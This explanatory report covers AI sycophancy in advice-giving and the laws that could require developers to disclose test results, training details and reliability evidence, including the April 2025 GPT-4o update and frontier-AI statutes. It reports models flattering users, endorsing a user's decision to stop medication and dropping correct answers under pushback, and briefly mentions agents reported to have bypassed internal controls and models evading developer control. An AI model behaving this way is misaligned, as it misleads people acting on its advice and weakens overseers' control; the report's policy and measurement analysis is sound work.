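# Requiring AI developers to publish sycophancy results, training documentation and reliability evidence

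## AI advice, sycophancy and the evidence developers hold

Some laws and proposals would make AI developers (the companies that train models such as GPT and Claude) disclose how their models behave when people ask for advice, and some of these laws already apply. They concern the results of sycophancy tests, documentation of how the developer trained the model, and evidence of how reliable its answers are. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Developers hold most of this information, and much of what they publish is voluntary.

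### Who asks for advice, and who answers

Advisory use means using a model for advice that a person may act on, such as advice about health, law, money or relationships. It is now common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons and 25% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. The figure depends on the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 20% of adults said in February that they get "medical advice" from chatbots. Some people who show a chatbot their lab results may not think of that as taking advice.

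AI developers can see how often people ask their models for advice, and about what. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations with its Claude models for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), removed repeat users, and ran a classifier over the roughly 639,000 that remained. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Some people said they were asking Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

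No outside researcher could have run that study without Anthropic's help, because the company holds the conversations. The study found sycophancy in 9% of all requests for guidance and 25% of those about relationships, though the exact figures deserve some caution because another Claude model did the grading. A person in one of those conversations sees only a single answer, not these rates. If the answer agrees that her partner is in the wrong, she has little evidence of whether the model would have said the same to her partner.

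The company a user deals with may not have trained the model. A deployer is a business or public body that offers or uses a product built on a model, such as a bank with a chatbot for its customers. The bank is only a deployer, whereas OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. The developer controls the training, while the deployer writes the product's standing instructions and decides what information about the customer reaches the model. That information can also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a profile matched to the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A developer's test of the model alone may therefore understate the sycophancy a deployer's customers encounter. The deployer could test the finished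 product, but it usually knows little about how the developer trained the model.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing to predict text. The resulting base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers turn it into one through further training, called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Engineers fine-tune the base model on ideal answers from people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the model's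 final behaviour.

Some of the scores typically come from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement. People compare answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The reward model learns to predict their picks and can then grade far more answers than people could read.

If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favour such answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to find which ones predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature shifted the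 probability of a choice by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

A modest preference can grow in training, however. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the procedure, the trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

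$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model goes along with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and that every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting one. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained model agrees about 40% of the time. With $\beta$ at 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. If the correcting answers earn the extra point, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. In general, agreement increases when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones, so under strong training a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough.

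Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour agreeing with users over correcting them. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the AI's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and had the reward models score them. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, which is a large minority for a reward that is supposed to teach accuracy.

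It is less clear how much the human choices themselves are to blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at the AI developer Meta, examined three datasets of such choices. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response, which weakens the claim that models learn to flatter because people reward flattery. But the datasets differ on some of the most important cases. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries, recruited for a project on diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether post-training encourages sycophancy therefore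 seems to depend on whose choices a developer used, on what questions, and with what weight, none of which an outsider can determine from the finished model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI gave two accounts of it. According to the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most of the detail comes from the second.

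OpenAI had already issued five major updates to the model in under a year. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memories of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

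The update then went through review. Results from OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, were generally good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users, also went well. Some of the expert testers, employees who spend long sessions with each candidate model, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. Nothing else in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

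The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the new reward signal also measured.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users quickly reported problems. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of US federal agencies, includes reports that ChatGPT had praised a deliberately ridiculous business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

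Before the release, people outside OpenAI could read the Model Spec and run public sycophancy tests, such as those Sharma and colleagues released in 2023, on the version of GPT-4o then in service. They could not know that OpenAI ran no such test before releasing an update, or that it had added a reward based on user ratings. OpenAI publicly reported its safety testing only for "big new launches". It expected this update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it, and it later conceded that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

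After the update was released, anyone could see from circulating transcripts that ChatGPT was behaving oddly, but not how often or why. On 29 April, OpenAI explained in general terms that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. It did not mention the favourable user test, the testers' unease or the missing evaluation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this first account "relatively thin" and was delighted with the far more detailed one that followed on 2 May.

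OpenAI's second account offers an early assessment that user ratings "likely" amplified the problem. It omits the weights of the reward signals and the results of the A/B test, so outsiders cannot check whether the ratings were the main cause. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. Georgetown Law's follow-up, *AI Sycophancy* (2025), listed questions for all developers, including whether they would commit to releasing the results of sycophancy evaluations before future rollouts. US state attorneys general later took up this subject in a letter to the companies.

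The quick correction in this episode is an argument against new rules, but a limited one, because the fault was glaring. Users noticed it within days, and OpenAI reversed the update almost as fast and then explained itself at some length. A user who gets a mildly partial answer has nothing so striking to share, and the 25% rate in relationship advice came to light because Anthropic searched its own records. A duty to publish only existing sycophancy results would have produced nothing in April 2025, because OpenAI had none for this update. The rule would also have had to require the test, or at least require OpenAI to disclose that it had not run one.

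### System cards and the three kinds of evidence

Such results fit best in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and limits. Some developers use the older name, model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, circulated in October 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted each released model to come with a short document stating its intended uses, the data used to train and test it, and how well it performed for different groups of people. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a tool that scored online comments for toxicity.

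A few pages of error rates can describe those narrow tools fairly well. A chatbot that people consult about chest pain, a tenancy dispute and a failing marriage is much harder to describe, so the documents have grown longer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to dozens of pages. But a long card may still not cover advice, and a card published only with a major launch will miss later updates like the one in April 2025.

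Sycophancy test results would have shown how often the model deferred to mistaken users before and after that update. Training documentation, which records the data, methods, rewards and intended behaviour that went into a model, would have revealed the new reward signal. Readers could then have considered whether that signal conflicted with the Model Spec.

Reliability evidence is broader than sycophancy results, covering how often a model is right in a given use, how consistent its answers are, and whether its expressed confidence matches its accuracy. A model can be unreliable without flattering anyone, for instance by giving every user the same wrong drug dose. OpenAI acknowledged in its second account that it had used its tests for hallucination (confidently stating made-up facts) more to track progress than to hold back a release. It promised to treat hallucination and reliability problems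 as possible grounds for blocking a release.

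## What a disclosure requirement contains, and what frontier AI laws require

A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator, an auditor or a business customer. Legislators use "transparency" for laws that require developers to do very different things. Six questions help tell these laws apart.

1. Who must disclose? Some laws cover only the developers of the largest models. A deployer that builds on another company's model then falls outside them.
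2. What must they disclose? It could be a test result, a description of the training, an account of the company's procedures, or little more than a release date.
3. To whom? Anyone can use published information. A confidential report to a regulator can contain more, but it helps users only if the regulator acts on it.
4. When? The duty could arise at each major launch, at every update or on a fixed schedule.
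5. Who checks it? A regulator or an auditor may do so, or nobody.
6. What happens if the developer fails to comply, or lies?

A legislature also has to choose between making developers publish the tests they have already run and making them run certain tests and publish the results. Publishing existing results takes little effort, and nobody in government has to pick a test. But such a duty would have produced nothing on sycophancy in April 2025, and a developer that tests for a fault and finds it looks worse to the public than a rival that never tested. A duty to test removes the rival's advantage, but someone must decide which test counts and on which version of the model, and developers may tune their models to that test. A less demanding option is to list some behaviours and make each developer state whether it tested for them, how, and with what result. A developer could lawfully answer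 that it had not tested for a behaviour, though saying so would be embarrassing.

Bills that require disclosure often also include audits, warnings or bans, which work differently. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a model or a company against stated criteria, and it may report its findings only to the company that hired it. A warning goes to the user. The notice under a chat window that the model can make mistakes applies to every model and doesn't indicate how often a particular one makes them. A ban forbids the behaviour. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A developer subject only to a disclosure requirement may keep selling a model that flatters its users, as long as it reports that the model does so.

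### A hard case and three sets of rules

Must a developer tell anyone if it finds, two weeks before a release, that its new model flatters people in distress? For example, the model praises a frightened user's courage when she writes that she is going to stop taking her medication. Nobody outside the company has used the model yet, so it has harmed nobody.

Such a duty is most likely to appear in laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which legislators usually define by the amount of computing used in training. California has such a law in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers can follow the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table summarizes the answers to the six questions for all three.

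| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Largely the same developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What | Basic facts about the model, a risk framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, incidents | Largely the same | A risk framework, a report on each model's systemic risks, serious incidents |
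| To whom | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office; the public, in summary, where necessary |
| When | By the release of a new or substantially modified model; incidents within 15 days | By release; incidents within 72 hours | By release; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Who checks | No routine outside check | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and often outside evaluators |
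| On failure | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that was more demanding than SB 53, and convened a group of experts to propose a policy instead. SB 53 puts their recommendations into law. A committee analysis for the California Assembly described it as "much narrower" than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

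*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute in AGORA's public archive of AI legislation, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer could provide nearly all of the required contents without testing anything: the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the company.

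SB 53 places further duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it. Their transparency reports must summarise the assessments they made under the framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may put this information in a system card. The law therefore requires testing as well as publication, but each company sets the terms of its own testing, and a vague framework is hard to breach.

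Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible rule because it lets readers see that something is missing and lets the state demand the full version later. Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months, and the statute exempts these summaries and incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report that anonymises and combines information about incidents.

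SB 53 is weakest on verification. A large developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, who alone can sue. The statute supports this objection, since it provides for no audits or regular inspections. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as a large developer, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

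*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favourable view of the same design, describing SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and provide evidence for them, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, the report said California still had to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be and which companies the law should cover. It also said the state needed a stronger system for evaluating models.

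Neither view makes much difference to the hard case, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes it. The developer must foresee a material risk that its model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
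- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Flattering a frightened user is not one of these acts. The single-incident rule is another obstacle. If bad advice seriously injured one user in a million, a product with 500 million users would injure 500 people, ten times the threshold, but in 500 separate conversations. A lawyer might argue that the release was the single incident, but praising a bad decision would still not be on the list of dangerous acts.

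The developer would not have to file an incident report either. One kind of "critical safety incident" involves deception by a model, but only when the model deceives its own developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deceiving or flattering users does not count. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only what a developer claims about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A company that published the transparency report and falsely added that its model never flatters anyone would risk violating consumer protection law, but probably not SB 53.

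An employee who wanted to report the finding would get little help from the statute's whistleblower protections, which cover staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act. California's general whistleblower law still applies, but it mainly protects people who report law-breaking, and the developer may not have broken any law.

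Even if SB 53 had covered sycophancy, it is unclear whether it would have applied to the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4o is one of them. An update also requires a new report only if the model is "substantially modified", and each large developer describes in its framework how it decides this. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it probably would not have classed it as a substantial modification.

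Legislators could fill the gap by adding an item to the transparency report that every frontier developer must already publish, but this would require a new statute. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but that review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it, and she complained in an accompanying memorandum that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), found that the amended act closely tracks SB 53 in many respects.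 As in California, some duties apply to all frontier developers and stricter ones apply to large developers, which must publish a framework and follow it.

The more important differences concern supervision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended Act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to demanding documents from reluctant companies. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. When Hochul signed the original bill, her office said the agreed deadline for reporting incidents was 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty was $1 million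 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's law almost certainly treats the hard case the same way as California's, because the amended Act adopted California's focus on catastrophic risk. The Department of Financial Services might use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail than California does. But the statute is about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. A rule on sycophancy would need some basis in it, and a developer could challenge the rule in court for lacking one. The Act takes effect in January, so this won't be known before then.

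Singer and colleagues also count Illinois among the states that have followed California's model. Its bill, SB 315, passed in 2026.

### The EU's Safety and Security chapter

The European Union started from a wider idea of risk. Its AI Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, and according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to make the draft address generative models. The finished Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they are meeting these duties.

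Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are mandatory, so a developer that doesn't sign must show the authorities in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted gave the European Commission the power, from 2 August 2026, to fine developers that breach them.

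Under the chapter, a signatory writes a framework, as in California, and for each model it gives the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these developers) a Model Report. This report describes the model, the risks the developer identified, how it tested for them, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It goes well beyond the summaries SB 53 requires, but most of it is for the regulator. A signatory publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. (The AI Act's separate rules on model documentation apply to general-purpose models more widely, and a different set again covers high-risk uses.)

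The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation fits the hard case less well than its name suggests, because the chapter defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The typical example would be a propagandist who uses a model to turn voters against a candidate.

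Some features of sycophancy match this definition. The model adapts its answers to the person, it can do so over many turns, and the user may be unable to detect it. But a sycophantic model has no obvious strategy, because it reinforces whatever the user already believes, and one user's delusion may be the opposite of another's. It also does not target a population, although a popular product may reach one. On the more natural reading, then, the developer in the hard case has not found harmful manipulation. That would change if its tests also showed that the model could use its agreeableness to lead people towards a chosen belief.

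A better route is the chapter's requirement that signatories also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A model that encourages distressed people to stop their medication could threaten public health if enough of them use it. However, under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A developer could correctly argue that small, old models also flatter their users. The AI Office could answer that only a very capable model is persuasive and popular enough for its flattery to affect public health. Both arguments are reasonable, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is systemic.

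If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it must test for it properly and describe the results to the AI Office in the Model Report. The public might get a summary. If the developer decides that the risk is not systemic, the chapter does not clearly require it to report the finding before release. It might later have to report a serious incident, for instance if a user's health was seriously harmed and the developer learned that the model had played a part. Of the three sets of rules, only the EU's might require the developer to tell someone before release, but even that duty is uncertain, and the report would probably go to an official.

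### Behaviour that has harmed nobody yet

Outside the frontier AI laws, most American disclosure duties arise from some kind of damage. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), reviews the duties that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. A company may have no clear duty to publicly disclose alarming behaviour it finds in its own tests if there is no breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no special rule for its industry.

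The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which Merken and Scarcella suggest might include concealing known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. A developer that advertised its model as a candid source of support, while holding test results that showed the opposite, would run a real risk of Commission action. One that said nothing about candour would be safer, though the Commission might still argue that its silence misled people. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to say less. The Commission would also have to learn of the test results before it could act on them.

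There are good reasons not to make developers report every odd test result. Testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and a large developer may see thousands of examples before each release, more than regulators could read. If companies had to report each one, and perhaps face press coverage of it, they might test less or record less of what they found. A developer may also fix a fault before release, and the public has less need to know about faults in a version it will never use.

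However, the argument for waiting until someone is hurt is weaker for advice than for a data breach. A company can usually establish that someone copied its customer records, but a person who stops taking her medication after a reassuring conversation may never connect the two, and her doctor may not know the conversation took place. Such harm can go unnoticed in any one case and still be considerable across millions of users, so a duty that begins with proven harm will often begin too late or not at all. A narrower duty would avoid much of the flood of reports. The developer would disclose how the released version performed on a stated test, including any known faults it had not fixed, but would not have to report each alarming transcript from the months before release.

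Federal proposals to close the gap have so far concentrated on behaviour other than sycophancy. Merken and Scarcella mention one bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", that would make companies report dangerous conduct such as attempts to evade human oversight, even if it caused no harm. Legislators had been debating stronger controls since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sycophancy in private conversations is less dramatic and has attracted less attention in Congress.

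### The federal bills and state law

For much of this period, the main federal question was whether Congress would stop the states from regulating AI, which lawyers call preemption. In November 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter from 36 attorneys general of both parties opposing any ban on state AI laws. The attorneys general argued that states could respond faster to new risks, and mentioned harmful interactions between AI systems and vulnerable people, including children and the elderly.

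In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, revived preemption by releasing a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered federal rules in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main requirements for frontier models as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification.

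In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have made more information public than SB 53 does, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. All frontier developers would have had to publish a transparency report covering each new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers would also have had to undergo an annual compliance audit and publish the auditor's report, with redactions. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have had to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess their precautions continually. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

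In exchange, the bill would have permanently barred new state obligations in the same field, a provision aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bar covered rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It exempted laws of general application, laws protecting minors, and rules on how people deploy and use AI. A state law requiring developers to publish sycophancy results might have survived, since sycophancy is not a catastrophic risk in the bill's sense. A state law requiring an outside auditor to confirm the results would have been less likely to survive.

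Opposition to preemption grew over the summer. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen wrote to the Senate asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal "floor" that states could exceed. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argued that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

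By early December the campaigners had largely won that argument in the three main federal proposals, though none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the proposals as they stood on 4 December and found that none would preempt stronger state laws, which it called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

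Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte had not joined the new version, although the two were still talking. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations. If it keeps the July bill's reporting rules, it would also make the most information public, because those rules call for published transparency reports and redacted audits.

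Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release. Under its licensing system, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Licensing would give the regulator a strong reason to demand evidence, but that evidence would not be public unless the law required it.

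The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three and the only bipartisan one. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, have released an outline and a discussion draft. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, internally or externally, and would require models to meet government safety standards. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and "increased transparency", but does not list the documents the public would see.

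The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does, so its main duties would not have applied to the hard case. Its transparency report might have covered the case, because the summary refers to "risk assessments" in general, but a developer would no doubt have read the phrase narrowly. Under the MONITOR Act, coverage would depend on what the regulator decided to ask for before granting approval.

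The SAFE AI Act has the most promising mechanism, because a government evaluator working inside the company could find the problem directly or read about it in the developer's own results. Whether the evaluator would look for it depends on the standards, and the debate around the bill has been about models that escape control or improve themselves. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision seems designed to protect companies whose systems a rogue agent breaks into. The distressed person in the hard case is the model's user, so they may not count as a third party.

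Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not start until the second half of 2028. Until then, states can still write their own disclosure rules for advice and sycophancy, and under all three bills they would keep much of that freedom afterwards.

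## How sycophancy is defined and measured

A state that required developers to publish sycophancy results would first have to define sycophancy, and researchers use the word for different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers published since 2023 to find out which behaviours the term covers. The choice of behaviour can reverse a model's ranking. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests how readily models validate people who ask for personal advice. A developer that had to publish "a sycophancy score" could honestly report only the test on which its model did better.

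### Four behaviours with one name

The woman in the hard case, who tells a chatbot that she is going to stop taking her medication, could meet sycophancy in at least four forms:

- She says that anyone can stop this drug overnight without ill effects, which is false, and the model agrees.
- The model correctly warns her that stopping suddenly is dangerous, she replies that it is wrong, and it withdraws the warning.
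- The model tells her that she is exceptionally brave and self-aware.
- The model tells her that stopping is the right decision.

A tester can check a false medical claim or a withdrawn medical warning against a reference book. Excessive praise and endorsement of a user's conduct are harder to test because someone has to decide how much praise or support the user deserved.

A model can show one of these behaviours without the others. It might maintain its warning and still praise her courage in every paragraph. In experiments cited by Ye and colleagues, Vennemeyer and colleagues adjusted agreement and praise separately by intervening inside a model. Training that removes one may therefore leave the other unchanged.

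Ye and colleagues sorted the behaviours by whether an answer favours the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Two of them independently assigned each paper to these categories, agreeing 88.3% of the time. The table gives the number of papers that studied each kind, and some papers studied several.

| What the answer favours | Openly | Through framing, omission or tone |
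|---|---|---|
| A claim that someone can check | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion, preference or interpretation | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

Most of the papers examined open agreement with a checkable error, the easiest kind of sycophancy to test because it requires only questions with known answers. Someone who asks whether to confront her sister is more likely to encounter the less studied kinds, such as an answer that leaves out the sister's side.

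Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers who had published on AI sycophancy or a related subject. Most were academics, and about two-thirds were in the United States. Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This means that differences between the behaviours explained about 18% of the variation in the ratings, and the rest came from differences between the experts and from noise. The average ratings were very stable (0.960), but largely because averaging over 106 people cancels out their individual differences. A legislature that asked two of these experts to define sycophancy might get quite different answers.

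The experts gave the highest average rating to changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back. They also rated unwarranted praise highly, at 1.74. When a model favoured the user's position, they rated open support (1.13) and subtle support (1.20) similarly. When it favoured the user as a person, they rated open forms at 1.15 but subtle forms at only 0.14, which is close to neutral. Many of the experts, then, would not count softening or avoiding criticism to spare someone's feelings as sycophancy. This makes it harder to write a rule about advice, because a model that doesn't mention the risk of stopping a drug may do more harm than one that calls the user brilliant.

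Some legislators have instead defined sycophancy by its effects. California's SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots (those that can sustain a relationship with a user), calls behaviour "excessively sycophantic" if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues point out that a company could comply only if it knew which behaviours impair autonomy, which the bill does not specify.

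### Giving up a right answer

Testers measure agreement with false claims by presenting them to a model and counting how often it affirms them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which the user kept insisting on the same falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed the claim in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it within one conversation, so a test with a single question could easily have missed the problem.

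The usual measure for pushback is the flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{right answers the model abandons after pushback}}{\text{answers that were right at first}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly. The tester replies to each answer with "I don't think that's right", and the model abandons 12 of its 80 correct answers. Its flip rate is 12/80, or 15%. The tester leaves out the 20 wrong answers because changing those may be an improvement. This is sensible, but it makes models harder to compare, because a weaker model that got only 40 questions right, probably the easiest 40, is scored on those alone.

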